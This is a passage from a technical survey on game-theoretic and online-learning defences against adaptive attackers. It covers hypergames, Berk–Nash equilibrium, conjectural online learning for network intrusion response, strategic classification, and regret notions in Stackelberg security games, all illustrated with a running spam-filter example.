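Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977. A hypergame has a separate list of players, actions and payoffs for each player, whereas an ordinary game has a single list. With a defender and an attacker, it is a pair (G_D, G_A), where G_D is the game as the defender sees it and G_A is the game as the attacker sees it. The analyst solves both games, takes the defender's action from the solution to G_D and the attacker's from the solution to G_A, and works out the outcome when both are played. In the simplest kind of hypergame, each player thinks that the other sees the same game. In a higher-level hypergame, at least one player knows that the views differ.

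The defender who overestimates the attacker's cost of disguise is in a hypergame if the attacker can't see her filter. The hypergame is the simplest kind if he assumes she knows the true cost, and a higher-level one if he knows about her mistake.

Hypergames can also describe a player who has never thought of some action. Suppose the defender doesn't know that spammers can disguise their messages. In her game the attacker has only one action, so she chooses the lenient setting and expects to lose 0.40. He disguises his message, and she loses 0.90. Adversarial risk analysis would not have prevented this, because she would have assigned probabilities only to attacks she knew about. Bennett and Malcolm Dando used a hypergame in 1979 to analyse the fall of France in 1940, when French commanders had largely discounted a major attack through the Ardennes.

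Hammar and colleagues' review of game models in network security includes two hypergame studies, from 2020 and 2022, both tested only in simulation. A hypergame doesn't explain where the players' views come from or how long they last. For example, the defender who had never heard of disguise would expect 40% of spam to pass but soon find that 90% did.

### Beliefs that fit everything a player observes

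Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined self-confirming equilibrium in 1993 to describe beliefs that experience does not correct. Each player's strategy is best given his beliefs, and those beliefs match everything he observes while the players follow their strategies. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, he can still be wrong about what would happen if he did something else.

In the filter example, let c be 0.45 and let the filter be strict. The attacker can't see the setting, but he does see which of his messages pass. Suppose he believes that the filter is lenient. He disguises his messages and expects 90% of them to pass, but only 50% do. If five of his first ten messages pass, Bayes' rule cuts the odds that the filter is lenient by a factor of about 165. Even if he started out 99% sure that it was lenient, he would be less than 1% sure after ten of twenty messages passed, so this belief cannot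 last.

Now suppose that he correctly expects half of his disguised messages to pass, but thinks that fewer than 5% of plain ones would. Disguise earns him 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, so he never tries a plain message or discovers that 10% would pass. The strict setting is the defender's best response to disguise, since her loss is 0.85 instead of 0.90. Neither player sees anything unexpected, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a plain message would earn him 0.10. If he sent a hundred plain messages out of curiosity, about ten would pass, and he would correct his belief and stop disguising.

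### The best-fitting wrong model

A belief can survive such experiments if the player's whole way of interpreting the results is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, which appeared in its final form in 2016, give each player a family of models, one for each value of a parameter θ. The true model need not belong to the family. They measure how badly a model fits by

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · Q(y | x) · ln [ Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ], summed over the player's actions x and their results y.

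Here σ(x) is how often the player takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability that result y follows, given what the other players do, and Q_θ(y | x) is its probability under model θ. K is zero if the model is exactly right about every action that the player takes. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one given his belief, and his belief gives positive probability only to values of θ that

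minimise K(σ, θ).

Because σ appears in this condition, the player's actions affect which model fits best, and that model determines his actions. The equilibrium is named after John Nash and the statistician Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that Bayesian beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models when all the available models are wrong.

Suppose the attacker believes that disguise always adds 0.5 to the chance of passing. In his family of models, a plain message passes with probability θ and a disguised one with θ + 0.5. This is right for the lenient filter, where the chances are 0.4 and 0.9, but wrong for the strict one, where they are 0.1 and 0.5. Facing the strict filter, he disguises everything and sees 50% of his messages pass. The model with θ = 0 fits this perfectly, so he concludes that plain spam never passes. He keeps disguising for a payoff of 0.05, when plain messages would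 earn him 0.10. The strict setting is again the defender's best response, so the outcome is a Berk–Nash equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. His mistake leaves both players worse off than in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where he would earn 0.25 instead of 0.05 and the defender would lose 0.65 instead of 0.85.

Experiments would not change his behaviour. If he sent a tenth of his messages plain, he would see 10% of those pass, and 50% of the disguised ones. The best-fitting θ would be about 0.041, which predicts pass rates of 4.1% and 54.1%. Both predictions are wrong, but disguise is still better by 0.05 under every model in his family. As Esponda and Pouzo point out, a player with a wrong family of models can stay wrong however long he experiments. An attacker who compared his average payoff from each action would notice the mistake, and learning methods that need no model of the opponent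 use this kind of comparison.

Defenders can make a similar mistake when they retrain. Suppose the attacker sees the filter and disguises his messages only when it is lenient. The defender assumes that the share q of disguised messages doesn't depend on her setting. If she is always lenient, she sees only disguised messages, estimates q = 1 and prefers to be strict. If she is always strict, she sees only plain messages, estimates q = 0 and prefers to be lenient. Her best-fitting estimate of q is the fraction of the time she has been lenient, and she is indifferent when q is 0.5. She therefore ends up lenient half the time, with an average loss of (0.90 + 0.45)/2 = 0.675, compared with 0.45 if she had stayed strict.

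Esponda and Pouzo give a similar example, in which a seller who is wrong about demand chooses between prices of 2 and 10. Neither price is an equilibrium by itself, because the data it produces make the other look better. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 in one period out of 36.

Every game in the Berk–Nash framework provably has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium. When the players' models include the truth, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if their observations single out one model of the results of all actions, and a self-confirming equilibrium if the observations leave the results of untried actions open.

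They also prove that if players learn by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on the fact that the probability players assign to a worse-fitting model shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. But neither behaviour nor beliefs need settle. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) describes an observer of a fair coin who thinks that the chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. Both models fit equally badly, so the observer keeps swinging between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other. The learning result for games is also limited because it assumes that each player treats the environment as stationary, which would be a mistake for a spammer whose opponent retrains every night.

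A wrong model can be harmless. In one of the examples from 2014, a worker faces a progressive tax but believes it is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income. He learns the right marginal rate for the income he earns, so he chooses the right amount of effort. If his model leaves out the fixed amount, he mistakes the average rate for the marginal one and works too much. A defender therefore needs a model that is right about the difference between her options, and the retraining defender's model is wrong about it.

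### Conjectural online learning

Hammar and colleagues turned this theory into conjectural online learning, a method for defending a computer network. Over a long period, an attacker tries to take over servers one at a time. At every step, the defender can either wait, with a loss that grows with the number of compromised servers, or recover them all, which interrupts service. The game is zero-sum. The attacker sees everything, including the defender's past actions, but the defender sees only the alerts from an intrusion detection system.

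Each player has a set of conjectures θ about unknown features of the game, such as the chance that an attack succeeds, and the truth may lie outside the set. The defender also has conjectures about how many steps ahead the attacker plans. At every step she does the following:

1. She reads the new alerts o and updates the probability ρ(θ) of each conjecture by Bayes' rule, in proportion to P(o | θ, b) · ρ(θ), where b is her previous belief about the number of compromised servers. She updates her conjectures about his planning in the same way.
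2. She draws one conjecture about the game and one about his planning at random, using these probabilities.
3. She updates b and works out what he would do if both conjectures were true.
4. She looks ℓ steps ahead and takes the first action of the plan that minimises the expected value of c₁ + γc₂ + … + γ^(ℓ−1)c_ℓ + γ^ℓ J.

In the last step, c₁ to c_ℓ are her costs over the next ℓ steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later costs count less, and J is her estimated cost if she returns to a simple base strategy afterwards.

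The defender acts as if the conjectures she has drawn were true, whereas in adversarial risk analysis she would average over all the possibilities. When she predicts the attacker's plan, she also assumes that he shares her conjecture about the network, so she doesn't allow for the differing views that hypergames describe. The attacker knows her conjectures and how far ahead she looks.

Hammar and colleagues prove that if she looks ℓ steps ahead and her conjectures predict those steps correctly, her cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) times the excess cost of the base strategy. With γ = 0.9, this factor falls below 1 only when she looks at least 29 steps ahead, and the computation grows exponentially with ℓ. Looking a few steps ahead may still work well in practice, but this bound does not guarantee it.

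Hammar and colleagues prove that the defender's probabilities concentrate on the best-fitting conjectures. For conjectures about the network, this result holds only if the network stops changing. If the players' strategies also converge, the players reach a variant of Berk–Nash equilibrium. Hammar and colleagues do not prove that the strategies converge, and they note that a steady state may not exist.

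The experiments used simulations based on about 100,000 measurements of alerts from a working copy of a network with 64 servers. In one simulation, the defender took 5 steps to recognise that the attacker planned one step ahead rather than two. In another, she took 18 steps to recognise that the network had 12 clients rather than 9. When the number of clients changed at every step, her beliefs never settled. In a simulation where attacks always succeeded, her models were wrong because she considered only success rates from 0 to 0.8. Her beliefs concentrated on the best-fitting conjectures, as the theorem predicts. The results for this case show how quickly her beliefs settled, but not how much worse she did because her model was wrong.

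The researchers also compared the computing time with that of other methods.

| Method | What it looks for | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectural learning, 2 conjectures about planning | Berk–Nash equilibrium | 6.7 |
| Conjectural learning, 8 conjectures about planning | Berk–Nash equilibrium | 137.3 |
| Conjectural learning, 192 conjectures about the network | Berk–Nash equilibrium | 29.9 |
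| Conjectural learning, 4 about planning and 192 about the network | Berk–Nash equilibrium | 194.6 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | Best response to a fixed attacker | 9.2 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Approximate Nash equilibrium | about 919 |
| Fictitious play | Approximate Nash equilibrium | about 4,800 |
| Alternating best responses | Approximate Nash equilibrium | did not converge |

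Hammar and colleagues say that conjectural learning converges faster than the other methods, but add that the methods can't be compared directly because they solve different problems under different assumptions. PPO was faster than most versions of conjectural learning, though it had the easier task of responding to an attacker who never adapts. The more useful result for a defender may be that her cost was far steadier under conjectural learning. When the players alternated best responses, it kept oscillating, much as it does in the filter example.

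Only one test ran on the copy of the network itself. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) argues that such tests matter because earlier response systems with optimality guarantees had been validated only by analysis or simulation. The test compared the method with Snort, a widely used program that blocks traffic according to fixed rules. Conjectural learning blocked about as little client traffic as Snort set to react to high-priority alerts, and about as much attack traffic as Snort set to react to medium-priority ones. It also adapted when the pattern of alerts changed halfway through. But the defender considered just two patterns of alerts, each of which was the true one for part of the test, and the attacker attacked at every step regardless of what the defender did. The test therefore shows that the method can adapt to a change the defender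 has anticipated, but not how well it works when her model is wrong or the attacker adapts.

### People who misread a classifier

The attacker in the filter example is wrong about a filter that he can't see. People can also misread a classifier that they can see, as Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, found. Their classifier accepts an applicant if a weighted sum of features reaches a threshold. The weights add up to 1, and applicants may perceive them as more equal than they are. One formula for this, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed for probabilities, replaces a weight z by

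p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ),

where a γ further below 1 means a stronger distortion. With γ = 0.5, an applicant would see weights of 0.7 and 0.3 as roughly 0.55 and 0.45, if the heavier feature comes first.

Suppose the threshold is 60 and the effort required grows with the square of the change in each feature. An applicant with scores of 40 and 60 makes the improvement she believes will pass with the least effort, but her true score reaches only 57.3 and she fails. An applicant with scores of 60 and 40 reaches 63.3, so some of the effort was wasted. Others give up when they could have passed, or work hard with no chance of passing.

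Such mistakes can help or harm the firm that uses the classifier. If the firm keeps its classifier fixed, the effect depends on who fails but would have passed with a correct reading. The firm gains if these are mostly unqualified people gaming the system, and loses if they are mostly qualified people. (The paper's formal proposition seems to have these two conditions reversed, since the paper's loss function and explanation both imply the direction given here.) In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that knows about the misreading and adjusts its classifier still does worse than it would with fully rational applicants. With a spam filter, if every attacker is unwanted, the defender loses nothing when one of them fails. But the filter example shows that an attacker's mistake can still hurt the defender if it leads to a more damaging attack.

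Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people misread weights in this way by asking 100 participants to advise a relative on preparing a college application. Each participant saw a bar chart of the true weights, then divided ten hours between two or four features, such as a résumé and a cover letter. The first four hours on a feature raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 points each, and any further hours by 1 point each.

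| Version | Participants | Best possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four features, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

With unequal weights, participants spent an average of 2.1 hours too little on the most important feature when there were two features, and 4.1 hours too little when there were four. With four unequal features, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important one, although the best answer was to spend none.

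These errors fit the theory that people misread weights, but they also fit simpler explanations. Participants may have read the chart correctly but failed to work out the best division of hours, or may have preferred to spend some time on everything, as Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge. Some also favoured whichever feature had the lower starting score, which the theory doesn't predict. The study didn't measure the effect on a firm, so the evidence that misreading can help or harm a firm comes from mathematics and simulated examples. Participants also answered only once, whereas a spammer gets feedback on every batch of messages. That feedback should correct his errors about the tricks he uses, but not about those he never tries.

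### Who chooses the wrong model

In both papers, Esponda and Pouzo take each player's family of models as given. They note in their 2026 chapter that no evidence ever leads a player in this framework to abandon his family of models, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people select models and which mistakes last. This gives the analyst a lot of freedom. In the filter example, an attacker who believes that disguise adds g to the chance of passing will disguise if g is above 0.45 and send plain messages if it is below, so the analyst can predict either behaviour by choosing g. Haile and colleagues raised a similar objection to quantal response, and the remedy is similar too. The analyst can fix g from independent evidence before looking at the attacks.

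A defender can rarely tell from attacks alone whether the attacker is mistaken, or how. If she is strict and sees only disguised messages, he may be right to disguise them because it costs him less than 0.4. He may also have guessed wrongly about plain messages, or be sure that disguise always adds 0.5. She could publish the true pass rates and commit to staying strict. If he had only guessed wrongly and believed her, he would switch to plain messages, and her loss would fall from 0.85 to 0.45. If he kept disguising, she still wouldn't know whether his costs were low or his model was wrong.

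She also can't easily tell whether her own model is wrong. Bayesian learning can make her almost certain of one conjecture even when every conjecture she considers is false, so her confidence is no evidence that she is right. She can compare her predictions with her records if she has tried more than one setting. The retraining defender would see at once that every message was disguised under the lenient filter and none under the strict one. But if a wrong model fits everything she has tried, she can't detect the error from her records.

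Language models might remove the need to write down the players' models by hand. In 2025 Quanyan Zhu, one of the researchers behind conjectural online learning, proposed games in which each player chooses a prompt and a language model turns it into an action. At equilibrium, no player would gain by changing their own prompt. A defender could use the same idea to forecast attacks by prompting a language model with what a spammer has observed and having it predict his next move. The forecast would still depend on a model of the spammer, but the defender could not list that model's assumptions. Zhu supported the proposal with illustrative examples, which do not test whether a language model makes the same mistakes as real spammers. A simple test would be to give the language model and real spammers the information that half of their disguised messages pass the filter, then compare their estimates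 of how many plain ones would.

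## Learning to defend by repeated play, without a model of the attacker

A defender who faces attacks every day can judge her defences by their results instead of predicting what the attacker will do. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) presents learning as an alternative to putting probabilities on the possible games or assuming that their unknown payoffs lie within known intervals. Conjectural online learning uses experience to choose among models of the attacker, whereas the methods below start from the defender's own losses. Their guarantees compare her total loss with what a single fixed defence would have lost. The methods differ in how they treat the attacks that the fixed defence would have met.

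### External regret and multiplicative weights

Let ℓ(i, a) be the defender's loss, between 0 and 1, when she uses setting i and the attack is a. Over T rounds she uses settings i₁ to i_T and meets attacks a₁ to a_T. Her external regret is

Σ ℓ(i_t, a_t) − min over i of Σ ℓ(i, a_t), summed over the rounds t.

This is her loss minus that of the best fixed setting against the same attacks. The multiplicative-weights method keeps it small. The defender starts by giving each of her N settings a weight of 1. In every round she does the following:

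1. She draws a setting at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. She observes the attack and works out what each setting would have lost against it.
3. She multiplies the weight of each setting i by exp(−η · ℓ(i, a_t)), where η is a small positive number.

With η = √(8 ln N / T), her expected external regret is at most

√((T ln N) / 2).

For two settings and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 59, or 0.006 per round. The proof uses the total weight of the settings. Each round, the logarithm of this total falls by at least η times her expected loss, less an error of at most η²/8. The total is also always at least the weight of the best setting, which is exp(−η × that setting's total loss). Her regret is therefore at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and the chosen η minimizes this bound.

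The method learns slowly when the settings have similar losses. In the filter example, a defender with this η who received 1,000 disguised messages in a row would still be lenient 24% of the time. In return, the bound holds for any sequence of attacks. It holds even if the attacker knows her method and current probabilities, as long as he acts before he learns which setting she has drawn.

The second step needs the loss of every setting, including those the defender didn't use. A mail service can get these losses by saving its messages and running the other setting on them once it knows which were spam. A defender who sees only the loss of the setting she used can run EXP3, which Peter Auer and colleagues introduced in 1995. It divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that setting and counts the loss of every other setting as zero. If she is lenient with probability 0.25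 and loses 0.90, she records a loss of 3.6 for the lenient setting. She records zero for it when she isn't lenient, so her estimate is 0.90 on average. The estimates vary much more than the true losses, and the regret bound rises to √(7TN ln N), which is about 312 for two settings and 10,000 rounds, or 0.03 per round.

The attacker can use the same methods. In a zero-sum game, if both sides keep their external regret small, the average frequencies of their actions approach a Nash equilibrium. The filter example isn't zero-sum, but it becomes zero-sum if each player also gains whatever the other loses through strictness or disguise, and this change doesn't affect either player's best responses. If c = 0.45 and neither side sees the other's choice, the defender would therefore be lenient about half the time on average, and the attacker would disguise about half his messages. Neither would need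 to know the other's payoffs or beliefs. In games that aren't equivalent to zero-sum games, these learners are only certain to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither side would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout.

### Stackelberg regret

The defender loses 0.65 in the mixed equilibrium, but could lose 0.45 or less if the attacker saw her filter. A learner who minimises external regret may never find the better result. Suppose that c is 0.45, the attacker sees the setting, and the defender is always lenient. He disguises every message, and she loses 0.90 per round. She would have lost 0.85 by being strict against the same disguised messages, so her external regret is only 0.05 per round. But a strict filter would have stopped him from disguising messages, and she would have lost 0.45.

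Stackelberg regret counts this effect. Let r_t(i) be the attack that the attacker in round t would make in response to setting i. The defender's Stackelberg regret is

Σ ℓ(i_t, r_t(i_t)) − min over i of Σ ℓ(i, r_t(i)).

| Share of rounds in which she is lenient | Loss per round | External regret per round | Stackelberg regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Half | 0.675 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
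| None | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |

Measured by external regret, always being lenient is no worse than always being strict, and switching between the two is better than either. The defender's external regret cannot fall below 0.025 here, because the attacker sees her randomly drawn choice before he acts and the multiplicative-weights bound no longer applies.

If he sees only her probabilities, she can still reduce her loss to about 0.425 by being strict just over half the time. Multiplicative weights bring her close to this strategy but do not keep her probability of being strict above one half. When it is below one half, he disguises his message, she loses about 0.875, and her weights move towards strictness. When it is above one half, he sends the message plain, she loses about 0.425, and her weights move back towards leniency. Her loss averages 0.65. Her external regret is close to zero, because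 either fixed setting would also have lost 0.65 on average against the same messages.

In *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) prove that the two kinds of regret can be incompatible. In their example, the defender chooses between two filters, h and h′, and each sender can edit his message slightly after seeing her choice. The table gives each filter's error rate.

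| | Messages edited in response to h | Messages edited in response to h′ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of h | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Errors of h′ | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The best filter to commit to is h, which has an error rate of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for h′. But a defender who uses h sees that h′ would have made errors on only 5% of the same messages, so her external regret is 0.15 per round. If she uses h′, her external regret is zero, because h would have made errors on 90% of the messages she received. That 90% overstates the error rate h would have if she used it. Three quarters of the mail comes from legitimate senders who fall just short of passing h and would edit their messages to pass it, but do not need to when she uses h′. Any defender whose external regret per round goes to zero must end up using h′ nearly all the time, so her Stackelberg regret stays near 0.05 per round.

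The error comes from testing one setting on messages that senders wrote for another. A defender with only a few settings can avoid it by using EXP3, which learns from the loss of the setting she used and ignores how the others would have scored on the same messages. If the attacker reacts at once to the setting he sees, EXP3 records a loss of 0.90 whenever the filter is lenient and 0.45 whenever it is strict, so it learns to be strict. Its bound of 312 over 10,000 rounds then applies to her Stackelberg regret.

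### Policy regret and attackers with a memory

Attackers often react late. A spammer who tests the filter overnight responds to yesterday's setting, and the loss that EXP3 records today then belongs partly to the wrong setting. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, allow for this by letting the loss in round t depend on everything the defender has done so far. If f_t(x₁, …, x_t) is that loss, her policy regret is

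Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

Policy regret compares the defender with one who used setting y from the start and faced the attacks that this would have provoked. External regret instead uses f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y), the loss from using y in round t while the attacker reacts to the settings actually used before. Arora and colleagues point out that no defender could use y throughout while the attacker reacts to other settings, and that a learner can keep external regret low by provoking attacks against which every setting does badly. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise holds that external regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

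No method can keep policy regret low against every attacker. Suppose the attacker decides on the first day whether to disguise all his later messages, and does so if the defender starts with the setting he thinks she is more likely to choose. Then, with probability at least one half, she loses at least 0.85 in every later round, whatever she does after the first. If she had used the other setting throughout, she would have lost at most 0.45 per round.

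Arora and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the attacker remembers only the last m rounds. The defender groups the rounds into batches of length τ, keeps one setting throughout each batch, and gives an ordinary learning method such as EXP3 the average loss of the batch. If that method's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), her policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Suppose the spammer responds to yesterday's filter and the defender keeps the same filter throughout each ten-day batch. If she switches from strict to lenient, she loses 0.40 on the first day and 0.90 on each of the other nine, an average of 0.85. If she switches back, she loses 0.85 on the first day and 0.45 on each of the other nine, an average of 0.49. These averages are close enough to the true losses of 0.90 for lenient and 0.45 for strict that she can learn that the strict filter is better.

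With EXP3, the best batch length grows as T^(1/3) and the regret bound grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. With two settings, a memory of one round, and 10,000 rounds of play, the bound is about 2,000, or 0.2 per round. Over a million rounds, it falls to 0.04 per round. The defender may learn faster than this, but the bound guarantees little until she has played for a very long time.

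### Learning what to commit to

The bounds above grow with the number of strategies, and a defender who can announce probabilities has infinitely many. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem in security games with n targets. In each round, an adversary picks an attacker from a known list of k types, and the attacker best responds to the defender's probabilities. The defender doesn't know which types will come or how often.

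The solution divides the defender's strategies into regions in which every attacker type keeps choosing the same target. Within a region, her loss changes linearly with her probabilities, so she needs to consider only the corners, or points just beside them if an attacker would be indifferent at the corner itself.

In the filter example, suppose the attacker's cost of disguise may be 0.42, 0.45 or 0.48. Attackers of these types disguise when they see that the defender is lenient more than 20%, 50% or 80% of the time, respectively. She then needs to consider only five strategies: always strict, always lenient, and lenient just under 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. If she learns each attacker's type after the attack, she can work out how he would have responded to all five, so multiplicative weights now limit her Stackelberg regret. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 90, or 0.009 per round.

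If the defender sees only the attack, she has to estimate how common each type of attacker is. In Balcan and colleagues' method, she does this by playing test strategies at random moments. When she is lenient 30% of the time, only the first type disguises its messages, so the share of disguised messages is an estimate of how common that type is. When she is lenient 60% of the time, the first two types do, so the share is an estimate of how common they are together. She can then estimate the loss of each of the five strategies from these two tests.

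With n targets and k attacker types, the defender's regret over T rounds grows as √(T n² k log(nk)) if she sees the attackers' types and as T^(2/3) · nk · log^(1/3)(nk) if she sees only the attacks. For 8 targets and 3 types, ignoring constants, the first bound falls below 0.1 per round after about 61,000 rounds and the second after about 44 million.

The list of types is essential. Balcan and colleagues construct a game with nearly 2^(T+1) types in which every method has a regret of at least T/2. In the first round, the adversary splits a range of defences in half and sends an attacker against whom only one half is safe. In each later round, the adversary splits the previous safe half in the same way. The defender can only guess which half is safe, so she is wrong half the time, while some defence lies in every safe half and would have lost nothing.

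*Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) considers a defender who has some information about each attacker before the attacker acts, such as where a message came from. If one of a known class of rules correctly predicts the attackers' responses from this information, the defender's total regret is at most a number that measures the complexity of the class, however long the game lasts. That number never exceeds the class's Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible predictor, which is at most 3 for a class of eight rules. This guarantee is far stronger than one that grows with T, but it requires the right rule to be in the class.

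Computing these strategies is also difficult. Balcan and colleagues aimed for low regret rather than speed, and some of their steps take exponential time. In *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Chen, Ji and Han (2026) instead add random noise to the record of past attackers. They then find the best strategy against the noisy record with an existing solver for Bayesian security games, so the defender can use standard integer-programming software.

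### Learning a whole classifier

A real filter has many continuous weights, so the defender cannot list the options worth considering. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, look for conditions under which she can improve her weights gradually. Their filter gives a message x the score β·x, and a higher score means that it looks more legitimate. Legitimate senders do not edit their mail. A spammer sees β and sends the message x̂ that maximises

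β·x̂ − d(x, x̂),

where d is his cost of changing x to x̂. She sees x̂ and later learns that it was spam, but never sees x or d, which can differ from one spammer to the next.

If the cost d is (σ/2)‖x̂ − x‖², the spammer raises his score by ‖β‖²/σ. This is the same shift as in Brückner and Scheffer's filter, except that the defender now doesn't know σ. The spammer's score after his response and the defender's logistic and hinge losses are all convex in β, so a local search finds the best weights. Dong and colleagues prove this for a broad family of costs that rise faster than the distance between the messages. If the cost rose only in proportion to distance, the spammer would either change nothing or gain by editing without limit.

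For legitimate mail, the defender can calculate how her loss would change with her weights β. For spam she can't, because the message would also change, in a way she doesn't know. She therefore adds a small random change to her weights, observes the loss, and uses it to estimate the slope. With d weights and n messages, the bound on her Stackelberg regret grows as √d · n^(3/4) when a constant share of the mail is spam, and as √n when there is none. Halving the bound on her average regret per message takes 16 times as many messages in the first case and 4 times as many in the second. Another algorithm has a bound that grows as √n even if every sender is strategic, but that bound also has a factor of d^9.5. With ten weights, and ignoring constants, its bound is better only after about 10³⁶ messages.

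These spammers gain from every increase in their score, even after the message passes. A spammer who only wants to pass would stop at the threshold, so a slight change in β can make the defender's loss jump. Chen, Liu and Podimata allow for such spammers, assuming only that a sender can move his message by at most a distance δ and picks the version that suits him best in the current round.

The Grinder algorithm uses δ, the most a sender can change a message's score, to work out how other filters would have done. Suppose a filter flags every message whose spam score is above a threshold, δ is 0.1, and a message arrives with a score of 0.40. Its original score was between 0.30 and 0.50, so the sender could have given it any score between 0.20 and 0.60 if the threshold had been different. A threshold of 0.15 would have caught the message whatever the sender did, and one of 0.70 would have let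 it through. The outcome is uncertain only for thresholds between 0.20 and 0.60. Grinder uses these ranges to divide the possible filters into regions, and updates the weight of each region as EXP3 would. Its regret grows roughly as √T, with a factor that depends on how small the regions become, and no method can do much better.

In simulations of 1,000 rounds with two features and senders who followed the model exactly, Grinder did better than EXP3 run on a fixed list of filters because it learned about many filters at once. Its performance worsened as δ grew. Chen, Liu and Podimata present Grinder mainly as a theoretical result, because it has to compute the volumes of its regions, and no efficient exact method for this is known. Even if a subroutine supplied those volumes, Grinder's running time would grow as T^d, which rules out a filter that uses dozens of words.

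Later work on online strategic classification studies other choices open to the defender. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) considers classifiers that randomise, and *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers whether the defender should keep the classifier secret.

### Attackers who plan ahead

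An attacker who expects to return may mislead a learning defender, for example by sending plain messages until she settles on the lenient setting. With c = 0.45, he loses 0.05 on each of these messages, but he later gains 0.35 more per round from a lenient filter than from a strict one.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, counter this by making the defender react slowly. They assume that the attacker values a payoff one round later at only γ times its size, with γ below 1, perhaps because he may be out of business by then. If she ignores what she learns from each attack for D rounds, misleading her now can gain him at most

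γ^D / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 53 rounds, this is about 0.04. Since a misleading plain message would lower his payoff by 0.05, he disguises the message. For γ = 0.99, she would have to wait about 760 rounds for the same result. In the model, the attacker knows her payoffs and her learning method, but the argument for delay doesn't depend on this, because payoffs that far ahead are worth little to him whatever he believes about her.

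Delay makes the attacker's choices nearly best responses, so the defender also needs a method that tolerates small deviations. For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues propose one called Clinch. It uses the fact that the best defence, once it wastes no protection on targets that he would leave alone anyway, is also the one that leaves him with the lowest payoff. Clinch keeps a range for how much protection each target has in this best defence, and repeats three steps:

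1. The defender tries the centre of the remaining ranges.
2. She sees which target he attacks.
3. She concludes that this target needs at least about as much protection as it just had, and raises the lower end of its range.

The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, n, whereas the best earlier method needed on the order of n³ tests. For 24 targets, ignoring other factors, that is 24 tests instead of 13,824.

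A defender who waits 53 rounds before using new data lets a new attacker with a better trick succeed for those 53 rounds, even if the attacker isn't trying to mislead her. She also has to know γ to choose the delay. Haghtalab and colleagues remove this requirement for security games and for pricing, but their regret bound is higher.

### Attackers who learn

The attacker may also have to learn what the defender is doing. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies an attacker who can't see the defender's strategy, so he forecasts it and best responds to the forecast. His forecasts need only be calibrated. In the filter example, this means that the defender is lenient in about 30% of all the rounds in which he forecasts a 30% chance of leniency.

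They prove that the defender's long-run average payoff can then reach, but never exceed, what she would get from the best commitment if she knew the attacker's payoffs and he saw her strategy. In the filter example, she can reach it by being lenient 49% of the time for long enough. His forecasts settle near 49%, he sends plain messages, and she loses about 0.425 even though he never sees the filter. She can't do better by fooling him, because in the rounds where he forecasts a given probability of leniency, her average rate of leniency equals that probability. Her average loss is therefore the same as if she had committed to it openly.

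Repeated play removes much of the need for the players to know each other's payoffs and conjectures. In a single round with hidden choices, they need that knowledge to reason their way to an equilibrium in which the defender loses 0.65. Over many rounds, they can reach the better commitment outcome without it. The spammer still needs enough feedback to estimate how often the filter is lenient, and he must act on his forecasts without error.

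How long this takes depends on how the attacker learns. An attacker has no swap regret if he could not have done better by consistently replacing one of his actions with another, for example by disguising every message that he sent plain. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game with M actions in which the defender can find the best commitment against any such attacker in polynomially many rounds in M, but needs exponentially many against attackers who choose actions by their average past results, as those using multiplicative weights do.

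Suppose, in the filter example, that the defender has been strict for 1,000 rounds and then tries the lenient setting. Plain messages have built up a lead of 50 in the attacker's records, and disguise reduces that lead by only 0.05 per round. He therefore takes another 1,000 rounds to switch, and until then she doesn't see his best response to the lenient setting. If each new test had to last as long as all the earlier ones together, 20 tests would take about half a million times as long as the first.

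*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) proposes shortening the search by giving the defender a simulator of the attacker. If experiments on the simulator lead her close to the best commitment, she can find it with a polynomial number of interactions, including those with the simulator. But the simulator is a model of the attacker, and she would need some way to check it.

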